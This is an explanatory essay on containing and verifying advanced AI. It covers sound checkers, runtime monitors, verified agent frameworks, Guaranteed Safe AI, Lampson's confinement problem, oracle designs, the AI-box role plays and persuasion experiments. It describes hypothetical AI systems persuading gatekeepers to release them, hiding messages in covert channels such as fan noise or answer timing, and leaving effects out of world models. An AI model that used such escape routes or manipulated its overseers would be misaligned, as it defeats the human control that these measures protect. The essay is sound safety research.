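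In the published version, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan use clearer terms, replacing "safe" with "accurate" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning". They say explicitly that they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior overall.

The published version also has a theorem about harm. If A always finishes and does no harm while it checks programs, then there is a harmless program that A can't approve, even though people who trust A can prove it harmless. This program is similar to Pérez-Acle's omitted program. The theorem shows that a sound checker must refuse some harmless program. It doesn't show that the checker must approve a harmful one, and people could approve this program by hand.

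They also prove a version with a time limit. For every limit T, some program has a short proof that it won't stop within T steps, but A must either run for nearly T steps or answer "don't know". If T is 2^300, people who trust A can settle the case in a few lines, while A would need longer than the age of the universe. This long running time applies only to A, the checker that the program was written to defeat.

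A system that gives probabilities instead of certainties must still refuse to judge some programs. Panigrahy and Sharan consider a system that always finishes and whose stated probabilities are within 0.25 of the true ones. Such a system must always abstain on at least one program that stops with at least 99% probability.

### Whether safety is too rare to find or verify

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes the much broader claim that five mathematical results together rule out safe, highly capable AI. Three of the supporting theorems are relevant to what a checker could achieve.

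One theorem concerns verification. Yao takes a logical formula with *m* variables and builds a policy, a rule that assigns an output to each input. The policy is unsafe on exactly the inputs that make the formula false, so verifying that it is safe on all 2^*m* inputs means verifying that the formula is always true, which is a coNP-complete problem. A single counterexample quickly shows that the policy is unsafe, but most computer scientists believe that no method can always quickly confirm that there isn't one. The theorem is correct, and it resembles Pérez-Acle's asymmetry between confirming harm and confirming safety, but for a finite number of inputs.

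Yao adds that verification stays this hard even if we tolerate some errors. But the proof covers only error rates below 2^-*m*, where *m* is the input length in bits, and a rate that low doesn't allow even one bad input among all the possible ones. Yao expects society to demand at most one failure in a billion, and says that such standards fall inside the intractable range for sufficiently complex systems. But that range shrinks as *m* grows. For inputs of 30 bits or more, 2^-*m* is below one in a billion, so the theorem doesn't cover that standard.

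About three billion random tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion. That would be little assurance if an adversary could search for the one bad input, as Yao rightly warns a capable AI might. This is a good reason to want a sound checker instead of a low average error rate, but it doesn't show that a sound checker is impossible.

Another theorem states that safe neural networks have "measure zero", which means that a network with randomly chosen parameters has zero probability of being safe. Yao first shows that a network's safety margin changes continuously with its parameters, but then claims that an arbitrarily small change can make a network with a positive margin unsafe. Continuity rules this out. Yao also reports an experiment in which 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372%) met a safety threshold. The experiment used simpler policies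 and a looser standard than the theorem, but its result does not support the claim that random sampling should find no safe policies.

The last of the three assumes that exactly one policy is safe and calculates that it is a tiny fraction of all possible policies. Correct addition is likewise a tiny fraction of all the ways to assign an answer to each pair of numbers, but engineers can build adding circuits because they design them rather than pick them at random.

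### How much usefulness would be lost

None of these theorems shows how many *useful* programs a sound checker would refuse. How much usefulness is lost depends first on what people submit to it. If they submit the superintelligence itself as a single program, a refusal means they can't use it at all, and a refusal is likely for a trained network. If they submit each program that the superintelligence writes, they lose only the refused program, and the system can try again.

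Refusals could block much less useful work if the system can try again. Suppose that a system writes a program that translates a document and then runs Omitted. A sound checker should refuse it, but the system can delete the last step and still translate the document. Most tasks have many solutions, and the checker has to approve only one. A superintelligence would also be good at finding proofs, so people could ask it for a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. If it was hostile, it might withhold the proof or do the job badly, but it could not get a program that violates the specification past a sound checker.

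How often sound methods can settle whether a program obeys a rule depends as much on the rule as on who wrote the program. Pérez-Acle tried his sound methods on all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a small language. They settled 98.2% of the cases for the rule about the safe, but for secrecy they settled only 42.6% of the programs whose true status he could establish. Nobody has comparable figures for the programs that people would want from a superintelligence.

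Refusals to judge would probably be most limiting where people have no exact rule to give the checker. Suppose that a superintelligence designs a drug and writes a program that prints the recipe. Proving that the program only prints text would be easy, but whether the drug poisons patients depends on human biology. If the specification covers only what the program does, the checker approves the recipe, but its guarantee doesn't cover the drug's safety. If the specification requires that the recipe harm nobody, a sound checker would need a proof about human bodies that nobody knows how to write, so it would have to refuse every new drug, including those that would cure patients.

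## Limiting a system's actions without predicting them

A sound checker has to reject some harmless programs because it classifies them before they run. Builders can avoid these rejections by letting any program run and limiting what it can do. A commenter on an online forum made roughly this argument in July 2016, in reply to the preprint of Alfonseca and colleagues' paper. In the commenter's example, the only way to hurt people is to press a big red button labelled "Harm the Humans". The undecidability theorem shows that no general procedure can tell whether a computer that is able to press the button will do so. The theorem doesn't rule out a useful machine with no access to the button, or one with a small device inside that destroys the machine if it gets too close to the button.

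Neither machine needs a harm detector. Suppose someone runs HaltHarm, the program that simulates a Turing machine T and then does harm, on a computer with no connection to the button. HaltHarm reaches its last line only if T stops, and that line has no effect without the button. People are therefore safe whether or not T stops, and nobody has to work out which it will do.

This approach, boundary enforcement, blocks forbidden actions at the point where a system acts on the world, without predicting its behaviour. The commenter doubted that people could isolate a real machine from the button so completely, but pointed out that the theorem does not involve this difficulty. The real world also has many such buttons, and nobody has a full list. Boundary enforcement therefore depends on covering every route to a forbidden action and on specifying which actions to forbid.

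### How computers confine arbitrary programs

Computers have long enforced boundaries of this kind. When several programs share a computer's memory, the hardware keeps each program to its own region. In a simple design, two registers (small stores inside the processor) hold the lowest and highest addresses that the running program may use, say 4,000 and 4,999. The hardware checks every address the program tries to read or write against these limits. It allows a request for address 4,217, but a request for address 5,000 triggers a trap. In a trap, the processor suspends the program and hands control to the operating system, which can end it.

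The hardware only compares numbers, so it doesn't matter what the program is for or who wrote it. No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever request address 5,000, but the hardware only has to detect that request when the program makes it.

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) gives a similar example about a disk's boot sector, which a computer reads when it starts up. The rule is that a program must never write to the boot sector, which in this example occupies cells 0 to 511. Judging in advance whether an arbitrary program obeys this rule is as hard as the halting problem, but a monitor can enforce it by checking each step just before it happens and ending the program if the step would write to one of those cells.

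Neither method works if the program can tamper with it. A program that could change the two registers could set its own limits, so the hardware must let only the operating system change them.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), asked which rules a monitor can enforce if it sees only the steps a program takes and can do nothing except stop the program. He showed that any such rule must meet three conditions:

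- It judges each run by itself, without reference to what the program would have done in other circumstances.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call rules of this kind safety properties. The term covers any rule that some specified bad thing never happens, whether or not the bad thing hurts anyone. One of Schneider's examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file, which could stop a downloaded program from leaking what it reads:

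```
file_read = no
before each step of the program:
    if the step is Send and file_read = yes, stop the program
    if the step is FileRead, set file_read = yes
```

This monitor stores a single yes-or-no value, however complicated the program is. Some other rules sound just as simple but cannot be enforced by stopping the program.

| Rule | Can a monitor enforce it by stopping the program? | Reason |
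|---|---|---|
| Send nothing after reading a file | Yes | The monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file |
| Reveal nothing about a secret | No | A leak depends on what the program would have done if the secret were different |
| Never keep a user waiting forever | No | No finite wait breaks the rule |
| Never keep a user waiting more than 60 seconds | No | Stopping the program does not stop the clock |
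| Never keep a user waiting more than 1,000 program steps | Yes | A stopped program takes no more steps |
| Deliver the service once the customer has paid | No | A stopped program delivers nothing |

A monitor of this kind can block a program's actions but can't make it act. It could stop an AI from switching off a hospital's ventilators, for example, but couldn't make the AI repair one that had failed. If the AI keeps the ventilators running, stopping it may do more harm than letting it continue.

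Hamlen and colleagues found that Schneider's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because the monitor also has to be able to intervene in time. Suppose a service lends a device to one program at a time and can't take it back. When a program signals that it has finished, the service lends the device to another program. The rule is that a program may send this signal only if it will never use the device again. To enforce the rule when the program sends the signal, the monitor would have to predict whether the program will use the device again, which is as hard as the halting problem. If the monitor waits until the program does so, two programs may already have the device.

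The same problem arises with anything people can't take back. Once an AI's design for a chemical is released, a monitor can't stop people from using it, so the design has to be judged before then.

Some rules that no monitor can enforce become easy to enforce if the program never receives the relevant information. Hamlen and colleagues describe a folder containing a file whose existence must stay secret. Whether a program leaks this fact depends on what it would do if the file weren't there. But an administrator can have every program altered before it runs, so that a request for the folder's contents returns a list without the secret file. No program can then react to the file, so nobody has to find out whether it would have. As with the machine that has no access to the button, this also rules out any useful work that requires what was withheld.

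*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends this theory to AI agents that use tools such as email and bank transfers. In Ray's model, a gate intercepts each action before it happens and must allow, block or replace it. Ray proves that a gate with correct information about the facts a rule mentions can enforce exactly the safety properties its memory can track. For example, it can cap the total an assistant pays each recipient per day and stop all messages after a user withdraws permission.

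Ray's gate can't ensure that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. Some older designs enforce such a rule by holding the payment back until the confirmation arrives, but Ray's gate must decide at once. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it may stop an agent that was about to confirm.

### Proving that the surrounding software obeys the rules

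A monitor is a program and may contain mistakes, but ordinary engineers write it and can keep it simple enough to verify. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies this idea to agents built on language models.

A language model acts on the world through an agentic framework, the ordinary software that carries out the model's requests, such as to open a file, and returns the results. Moon and Varshney prove, without assuming anything about the model's goals or abilities, that the framework produces only permitted effects.

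The proof uses Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks that code meets stated conditions. It represents the AI as a procedure that returns a value of a type called Action, which lists every kind of request the framework accepts. The procedure has no code, so the verifier accepts a proof only if it holds for every action the procedure could return. Such a proof covers a helpful model, a program that picks actions at random and a hostile superintelligence.

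The theorem compares an abstract model M, a short description of how a safe framework behaves, with a more detailed model I of how the real framework operates. At each step, the system is in some state *s*, the AI issues an action *a*, the framework emits an event *e* (what actually happens at the boundary, such as opening a file), and the system moves to a new state *s*′. The policy Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′) is true if the step is permitted. Refusing an action counts as an event with no effect. The theorem has two assumptions:

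1. Every step of M satisfies its policy Π_M, whatever sequence of actions the AI issues.
2. I refines M. Both start in matching states, and whenever I takes a step, M can respond to the same action with a matching step that leads to a matching state. If M's step satisfies Π_M, then I's step satisfies its own policy, Π_I.

The conclusion is that, for every sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂, … and every i ≥ 0,

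Π_I(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁)

In words, whatever the AI requests and however long it continues, the framework never emits an event that the policy forbids.

The proof compares the two models step by step, starting from matching states. When the AI issues its first action, model I takes a step. The second assumption guarantees that model M can take a matching step, and the first guarantees that M's step is permitted, so I's step is permitted too. Both models are again in matching states, and the same argument applies to the next action. Showing that a real framework meets the two assumptions takes most of the work.

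Moon and Varshney did this for PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines. Their version accepts four kinds of action. The policy lets an agent read files only inside a chosen workspace folder, call only approved tools, and take no more than a set number of steps. Dafny then translated the verified code into Python. When they tested the result with a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events.

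### What people still have to trust

This guarantee holds even if the AI, its training and its prompts can't be trusted, but it relies on trusting the policy, the rules for matching the two models, Dafny's verifier and compiler, and a small piece of code that turns the model's output into actions. The proof doesn't cover timing, hardware faults or several processes running at once.

The most demanding assumption, which Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, is that every effect the agent can have on the world passes through the framework. If the agent can reach the network another way, the theorem does not cover what it does there. Schneider described the same difficulty in 2000. His rule against sending works only if the monitor recognises every way of sending a message, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target".

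An interface can also be too broad to protect anyone. If one of the permitted actions is "run any command on this computer", the agent may delete every file while the framework correctly emits only permitted events. Moon and Varshney therefore advise developers to offer a small set of specific actions. This restriction makes a coding agent less useful, because much of its usefulness comes from access to a general command line.

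They argue that their guarantee doesn't weaken as models become more capable. This is true of the theorem, which already covers every possible sequence of actions, but less true of the assumptions. A weak model might never find an effect that the framework fails to control, whereas a superintelligence might find it in minutes. Greater capability therefore makes such a gap more dangerous, though no more likely to exist.

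Moon and Varshney also explicitly exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation from the guarantee. The framework can check that a message goes to an approved address, but not whether the message is true or manipulates its reader. A system that answers questions would therefore satisfy a policy of this kind even if it persuaded its operators to let it out.

### Permitted actions that add up to harm

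Even a perfectly enforced rule may fail to stop the harm it was written to prevent. Suppose Ray's daily limit on what an assistant may pay each recipient is £1,000. A thief with fifty accounts could receive £50,000 a day without breaking the rule. A limit on total payments would stop this, but only if somebody thinks of it first. The specification gap is the difference between what people want a rule to achieve and what its exact wording requires.

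PocketFlow's rule about files could have the same weakness. Its formal version requires each file's path to start with the workspace folder's path. On most computers, two dots in a path mean "go up one folder", so `workspace/../private` meets this requirement but leads outside the workspace. Unless other software resolves such paths first, the agent could still read private files even with a valid proof.

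Moon and Varshney found a less visible failure in their own experiments. They used language models to write the formal specifications, usually without access to the framework's code, so that the specification wouldn't just describe whatever the code did. For comparison, they also gave a model the code. One agent was allowed to read only documents on an approved list, but the standard specification template had no place to record documents, though it did have a list of tools called. The model without access to the code used this tool list for documents, so the proof did show that every document was approved. The model with access left the tool list empty because documents aren't tools, so the rule that everything on it must be approved was true only because there was nothing to check.

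Dafny accepted both proofs, and both specifications passed the three quality checks that Moon and Varshney had designed to catch empty or undemanding ones. The second agent had a machine-checked guarantee that didn't restrict what it could read.

Stricter rules can close some of these gaps, but they make the system less useful. Schneider's rule, which forbids sending any message after reading a file, would stop an assistant from emailing confidential files, but would also keep the assistant from answering most correspondence. People would prefer a rule that forbids only harmful messages. There is no agreed formal definition of harm to people, though, so the gate would need a judge of what each message means, and that judge can make mistakes.

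Ray's example is a rule against emailing personal information to anyone who isn't on an approved list. Checking the address is easy, but deciding what counts as personal information requires judgement. If a harmful and a harmless email look the same to the judge, no threshold can separate them. Ray proves that, for a fixed stream of proposed actions, the information available to the judge sets the best possible trade-off between missed violations and needless blocking. Combining judges or adding software doesn't improve this trade-off unless the additions use new information.

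In practice the stream of messages can change, because an agent may reword a message after a refusal. Ray shows that testing a gate on messages collected without it may not reveal how well it will work once the agent can respond to it. A gate calibrated on ordinary messages may also fail against someone who deliberately disguises a violation. For rules of this kind, he offers only statistical bounds under stated conditions, and sometimes a gate can meet a bound only by blocking everything.

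### Adding a model of the world

A rule about actions takes no account of what happens afterwards, such as whether opening valve 4 scalds someone. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper by David Dalrymple and 16 colleagues, proposes to include such consequences in the proof. The approach has three parts:

- a world model, which describes what would happen as a result of each output from the AI
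- a safety specification, which states what must not happen
- a verifier, which checks that the AI's output meets the specification according to the world model

Suppose an AI that runs a factory proposes to open a valve. The world model describes how steam moves through the pipes, and the specification requires the chance of steam entering an occupied room to stay below one in a million. The valve opens only if the verifier confirms a proof that opening it meets the specification. This approach is a form of containment because the AI does not act on the world directly.

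The software developer Andrew Dickson argued against the idea in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). His main objection is that proofs are about symbols, and no set of symbols captures the physical world exactly. When the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers had formally verified that its software was free of certain internal faults, but they had no proof that it would land safely. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software, so this kind of verification doesn't address the other 80% or so.

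Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the position paper, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be useful without being exact. For example, a model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If the real temperature is 31, the model is imprecise but correct, and a proof that the equipment is safe below 50 degrees still applies. She calls such a model a sound overapproximation because it allows for everything that can happen and some things that can't.

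The proof may also only bound the risk, for example by showing that a temperature has at most a 1% chance of exceeding its limit. Such a bound can still be a guarantee if the model is sound, although Dickson portrays supporters of the approach as promising a failure rate of zero.

The disagreement is strongest over biology. Dickson considers a machine that makes DNA to order and comes with a proof that it can't make anything harmful. He argues that such a proof would require simulating a virus inside a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell of two billion atoms, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

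Ammann proposes a much narrower check. To show that a virus can't infect people, one would compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, so it would be sound but not complete. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says proposals of this sort would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

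The narrower check is more plausible than simulating the whole body, but it guarantees less. A bacterium can kill people by making a toxin, without entering a human cell. Each route to harm would need its own model, and the guarantee would cover only the routes somebody had listed.

People are even harder to model, and one commenter on Ammann's reply asked how anyone would construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Ammann considers the approach unsuitable for chatbots and for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She recommends it for areas that science already describes well, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

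She also wants a second safeguard in case the model is wrong. While the system runs, a monitor compares events with the model's predictions and hands control to a simpler backup if they differ. The guarantee depends on the model being right, so the monitor is useful even when there is a guarantee, though another commenter on the same essay called it pointless in that case.

The backup can also make the proof easier. The verifier only has to prove that, over the next couple of steps, the system will stay in a condition from which the backup can recover, not that a capable AI controller will always behave safely. If it can't prove this, the backup takes over. Switching to a backup helps when stopping the system may itself be dangerous, provided that engineers can build a backup that is safe in every condition the proof allows.

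Finally, Dickson asks how people can know that a given machine is the one the proof describes. A valid proof about a circuit design doesn't show that the factory built the circuit correctly or added nothing to it. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods for tying a proof to a particular system, but she accepts that people would also have to trust the hardware.

### The programme since 2024

The main attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, hoped this would help build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a gatekeeper of this kind.

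The plan has changed a great deal. ARIA had planned to pay a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that he now thought general models would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA cancelled the plan for a specialised team and moved the £18 million into tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs.

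Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple has become an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, which ends in late 2027, now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA will not go ahead with a planned second round of projects on physical systems.

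One project Dalrymple suggested is a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. It would restrict access to the systems an AI might attack instead of confining the AI itself, so it could help even if the AI's developers had made no attempt to contain it. But it would protect only the systems behind it, and everything else would still depend on somebody controlling the AI.

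### What cheaper proofs change

Until recently, one of the main reasons engineers verified so little software was that proofs took so much work to write. Ammann's reply to critics mentions seL4, a small operating-system core whose complete verification took a great deal of skilled labour. AI has quickly reduced this work, as Alpöge's Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows.

Moon and Varshney's work is a more direct example, because language models wrote the formal models and proofs for PocketFlow. Each complete run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens, and Dafny took between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds to check each path through the agent. This example has only four kinds of action, and a commercial framework may have dozens. Even so, the work of writing proofs is becoming a weak reason to leave a containment layer unverified.

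This progress doesn't answer Dickson's objection. He had already accepted that AI would get better at proving theorems, but he thought the difficulty was in describing the world and defining what counts as safe. A proof about a power grid might assume that a certain line can carry 400 amps. If a corroded joint has reduced this to 300, the line overheats even though the proof is still valid. An inspection might reveal the fault, which a longer proof wouldn't do.

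As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining risk lies in the specifications and assumptions, and Ammann wants new tools to help people examine them. AI can help here too, for example by searching for cases in which a rule permits something the people who wrote it would reject. But in her reply to critics, she advises against letting AI write the world model on its own. A hostile system could leave out of the model an effect it planned to use, and the verifier would then approve the plan.

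A superintelligence might also know of effects that its human reviewers don't. Ammann limits guaranteed safe AI to systems that can't discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. If a superintelligence could do that, checking the world model against known physics would not show that the model was sound.

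## Whether a confined system can be useful and stay confined

Even a perfectly enforced boundary has to let the system's intended output through. A system that sends nothing out can't do harm by this route, but it is useless. Useful output changes what people do, and a hostile system could choose its output for that effect. Builders who want both usefulness and confinement therefore need output that helps people without giving the system much influence over them.

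### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson worked on a version of this problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. He wanted to confine a program that a customer uses but someone else owns, so that it returns its result to the customer without leaking the customer's data to the owner.

Some leaks use ordinary storage, as when the program writes the data to a file that the program's owner can read later. Others use a legitimate channel to carry more information than it is meant to. Lampson's example is the bill for the service, which the owner has to see. A charge anywhere from £1.00 to £11.23 has 1,024 possible values, so the program could reveal ten yes-or-no facts about the customer through the price alone.

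A covert channel is one that nobody intended to carry information. For example, a busy program slows down the computer it runs on, and other programs can detect the slowdown. The signal may be faint and slow, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code can transmit a message reliably as long as the effect isn't zero. Yampolskiy's *The AI containment problem* gives the example of an AI that signals by controlling a cooling fan.

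Forbidding the program to call any other program would prevent leaks, but Lampson thought this quite impractical. He proposed instead that the customer determine everything the program puts into channels that could leak information. For example, the customer could work out the bill from published prices, and the program's owner could refuse the job if the sum was wrong. To close covert channels, the operating system might have to slow the program down or add pointless disk activity. Lampson expected this to be inefficient and suggested limiting the rate of leakage as a less demanding alternative. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in 1975 that closing the covert channels seemed to reduce performance unreasonably, whereas the other channels could be closed with little overhead.

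A covert channel also needs a receiver. Lampson's program has an owner waiting for the data, but a confined AI may have no accomplice outside who can decode its signals. More seriously, Lampson's rules don't restrict what the program tells the customer. He recognised that a program might do its job badly and saw no general technical remedy except certifying it, but the customer would at least have the wrong results as evidence. If a superintelligence gives people a harmful answer, the evidence may come too late to prevent the harm.

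### Why a leakproof system would be pointless

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered a design in which a superintelligence lives in a virtual world inside a computer and no information gets out. He concluded that this "leakproof" confinement is impossible, or at least pointless. People have to observe the virtual world to benefit from it, and as soon as they do, information leaves it and affects them. They would presumably also be able to give the system more access, so it could get out by persuading them to do that. It might, for example, tell them about the diseases it could cure if it were free.

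Chalmers thought that a confined system could get itself released without talking to anyone. If it had read human texts, it could learn enough psychology to behave inside its virtual world in ways that would lead observers to release it. Confinement would therefore also require keeping information from getting in, including clues that the virtual world was designed. Developers of current language models have already given up this protection by training them on enormous amounts of human writing.

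A useful system can hardly avoid affecting people. Chalmers further claims that a superintelligence will almost certainly escape if it wants to, which is a prediction about how easily people can be influenced. A weather forecast affects people too, but it gives the forecaster little power over them. Many kinds of output are more limited than free conversation, and some of them may be useful without being very dangerous. Chalmers thought virtual worlds were worth using for early systems, even though he expected them to fail against a superintelligence.

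### Systems that only answer questions

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) argues that an "Oracle AI", a system that acts on the world only by answering questions, might be safer than an unrestricted one but would still be potentially dangerous. An answer can be a plan, a recipe or a program, and people who follow it act on the system's behalf. If health officials ask how to stop an epidemic and follow a 400-page answer that none of them fully understands, they are in much the same position as if the system were acting directly.

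Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, proposed a stricter protocol, which he hoped would delay any harm while letting people benefit from the system. At its narrowest, the protocol allows only yes-or-no answers. Babcock and colleagues, who describe the restriction as a small number of multiple-choice questions, think it would stop an AI from talking its way out but would make the AI much less useful and much harder to develop.

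### What a limit on bits secures

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information. Twenty such answers have 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible combinations, so they can select one message from a list of that length, but only if the person receiving them already has the list. If the system has to spell out its own words in a 26-letter alphabet, twenty bits are enough for any four letters but not for any five, so it couldn't make a long emotional appeal.

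The limit can support a guarantee if people decide in advance how they will respond to each answer. Suppose engineers verify that two bridge designs are safe, then ask the system which is cheaper to maintain. A hostile system could make them build the bridge that costs more to maintain, but not a dangerous one, however clever it is. This method soon becomes impractical as the number of answers grows. If twenty such answers jointly determined the design, the engineers would have to verify more than a million bridges, and with forty, more than a trillion.

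Even a one-bit answer from a confined system can do enormous damage. If a government asks whether a new vaccine is safe and will give it to everyone if the answer is yes, a false yes could kill millions of people. The harm depends on what people have agreed to do in response, which the number of bits doesn't measure.

An answer can also carry more bits than it appears to. If a system can choose which second of a minute to answer in, each yes or no becomes one of 120 possible signals, and twenty answers carry about 138 bits instead of 20. Operators could prevent this by releasing every answer at a fixed time, which is the kind of enforcement Lampson had in mind. Even at one bit each, twenty answers a day add up to 7,300 bits a year. Lampson required a confined program to keep no memory from one use to the next. Applying this rule to an AI would make it harder for the AI to spread a message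 over many answers, but would also prevent it from building on its earlier work.

Some valuable answers are short enough to send through a very narrow channel. People can learn the smallest prime factor of a composite 1,000-bit number from at most 500 yes-or-no answers, one for each binary digit of the factor, and then check by division that it is a factor. Other answers are far too long. Alpöge's Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines, and even if each line took only one yes-or-no answer, a system limited to twenty answers a day would need about 2,300 years to deliver it.

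But nobody needs to read that proof, because the confined system could send it to a proof checker that releases only its verdict. People would then learn from a single bit that the hypothesis is true. This makes a one-bit channel very useful, but only for questions that people can state exactly.

### The AI-box role plays

If people talk freely with a confined system, their safety depends partly on whether it can persuade them to release it. Yudkowsky tested this with a role play in which one person plays the AI and another plays a gatekeeper, who alone can release it. They exchange text messages for at least two hours. If the AI is still confined at the end, the person playing it pays the gatekeeper a small sum.

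Yudkowsky wrote detailed rules after the first two games. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats, and has to convince the gatekeeper to release the AI voluntarily, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the right words doesn't count. The gatekeeper has to keep talking, but may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. The AI player decides the result of any test within the story, so if the AI hands over a cure for cancer, the gatekeeper can't announce that it killed the patients. The players may reveal only the outcome, unless both agree to reveal more.

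Yudkowsky played against Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10 and against David McFadzean in July 2002 for $20, and both let him out. He later played three games for higher stakes, won the first, lost the other two and then stopped. Tuxedage describes a similar record in *AI Box Experiment Update #3*. After winning a game, Tuxedage wanted to see whether the win had been luck, so played the two challengers who offered the most money and lost to both.

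This is weak evidence, and Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal". There were few games, the players volunteered, and outsiders can't tell whether the gatekeepers took their role seriously. Yudkowsky wanted secrecy because people who read the winning argument would say it wouldn't have worked on them. He may be right, but the secrecy also prevents anyone from learning what worked and training gatekeepers to resist it.

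Another problem is that a gatekeeper who stands to gain only $10 has little reason outside the story to keep refusing to release the AI. The AI player's losses in games with more money at stake suggest that the amount matters, but there were too few games to establish this. A real gatekeeper would have far more to lose by releasing a dangerous AI, but a real AI could also offer real rewards, which the game's rules forbid.

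The wins do count against the confidence of Yudkowsky's early opponents, who had said they couldn't imagine being persuaded even by a superhuman AI and were then persuaded by a human. A superintelligence would presumably be more persuasive. But the game assumes that a single person can open the box and can't consult anyone. Yudkowsky suggested variants with a committee of gatekeepers, and builders could go further by providing no means of release. The system would then have to persuade people to do something more complicated than agree to release it.

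### Controlled experiments on persuasion

Researchers have since run much larger experiments on how persuasive AI is. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) summarises two from 2025. In one, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human without such information in 64.4% of the comparisons that weren't ties. The other tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. A model's size affected its persuasiveness much less than its later training and instructions did, so developers can't judge how persuasive a model will be from its size alone.

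*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment, begun in August 2025, that compared several chatbots with a human advocate on immigration. Every chatbot changed people's views more than the human did. However, the human appeared only in a 30-to-60-second video and couldn't answer objections, so the comparison favoured the chatbots.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, gave the human persuaders a much better chance. People in their main experiments rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. A control group discussed a non-political topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed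 for prizes of up to £1,000. Most of the debaters later returned for eight hours of coaching, with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
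| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans. The AI was also more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting donations to Save the Children.

Much of the AI's lead came from writing faster and longer replies. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

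This experiment shows that a narrower channel can make an AI less persuasive. But the restriction removed only about 4 of the AI's 14 points, and the slower AI still matched some of the best debaters in the world. The restriction was also mild. The slower AI wrote roughly 330 words per conversation, which can convey far more than twenty yes-or-no answers, and the experiment didn't test a channel that narrow.

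Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, studied a situation closer to a gatekeeper's. Their 120 participants made decisions with an AI's help, such as whom to hire or how much access to their files to give a coding assistant. When the AI had a hidden goal, 65.4% of the decisions served that goal. That figure fell to 30.4% when a second, weaker AI followed the conversation and privately warned the participant about manipulation. The 65.4% somewhat overstates the AI's influence, since it includes people who would have made the same choice anyway.

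Most participants in these experiments had no particular reason to resist. Shifting someone's opinion about a policy is easier than making a trained guard break a rule, especially a guard who knows that the system may be hostile. But none of the AIs was a superintelligence, and a typical conversation in Hackenburg and colleagues' first study lasted 14 minutes, whereas a gatekeeper might talk to a confined system every day for months. The experiments don't show that every gatekeeper would give in, but relying on a gatekeeper's resolve alone would be unwise.

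### Imperfect containment during testing

In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy agree with the critics that containment is not a long-term solution. They want to use it to develop systems that are safe for other reasons, such as having learned what people value or accepting correction. Developers are unlikely to get such properties right the first time, so they need somewhere to make mistakes. A container that couldn't hold a superintelligence might still hold the weaker systems on which developers make many of those mistakes.

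They recommend combining several different barriers with alarms, because they don't expect any single barrier to be enough. Every major sandboxing or virtualisation product they examined (software that isolates one program from the rest of a computer) had critical flaws discovered within the previous two years. If three barriers each failed one time in ten, independently, all three would fail together one time in a thousand. However, an intelligent attacker makes independence doubtful, because the skill needed to defeat one barrier probably helps with the next. Alarms would still help, since an attack on an inner barrier may alert the developers while the outer ones hold.

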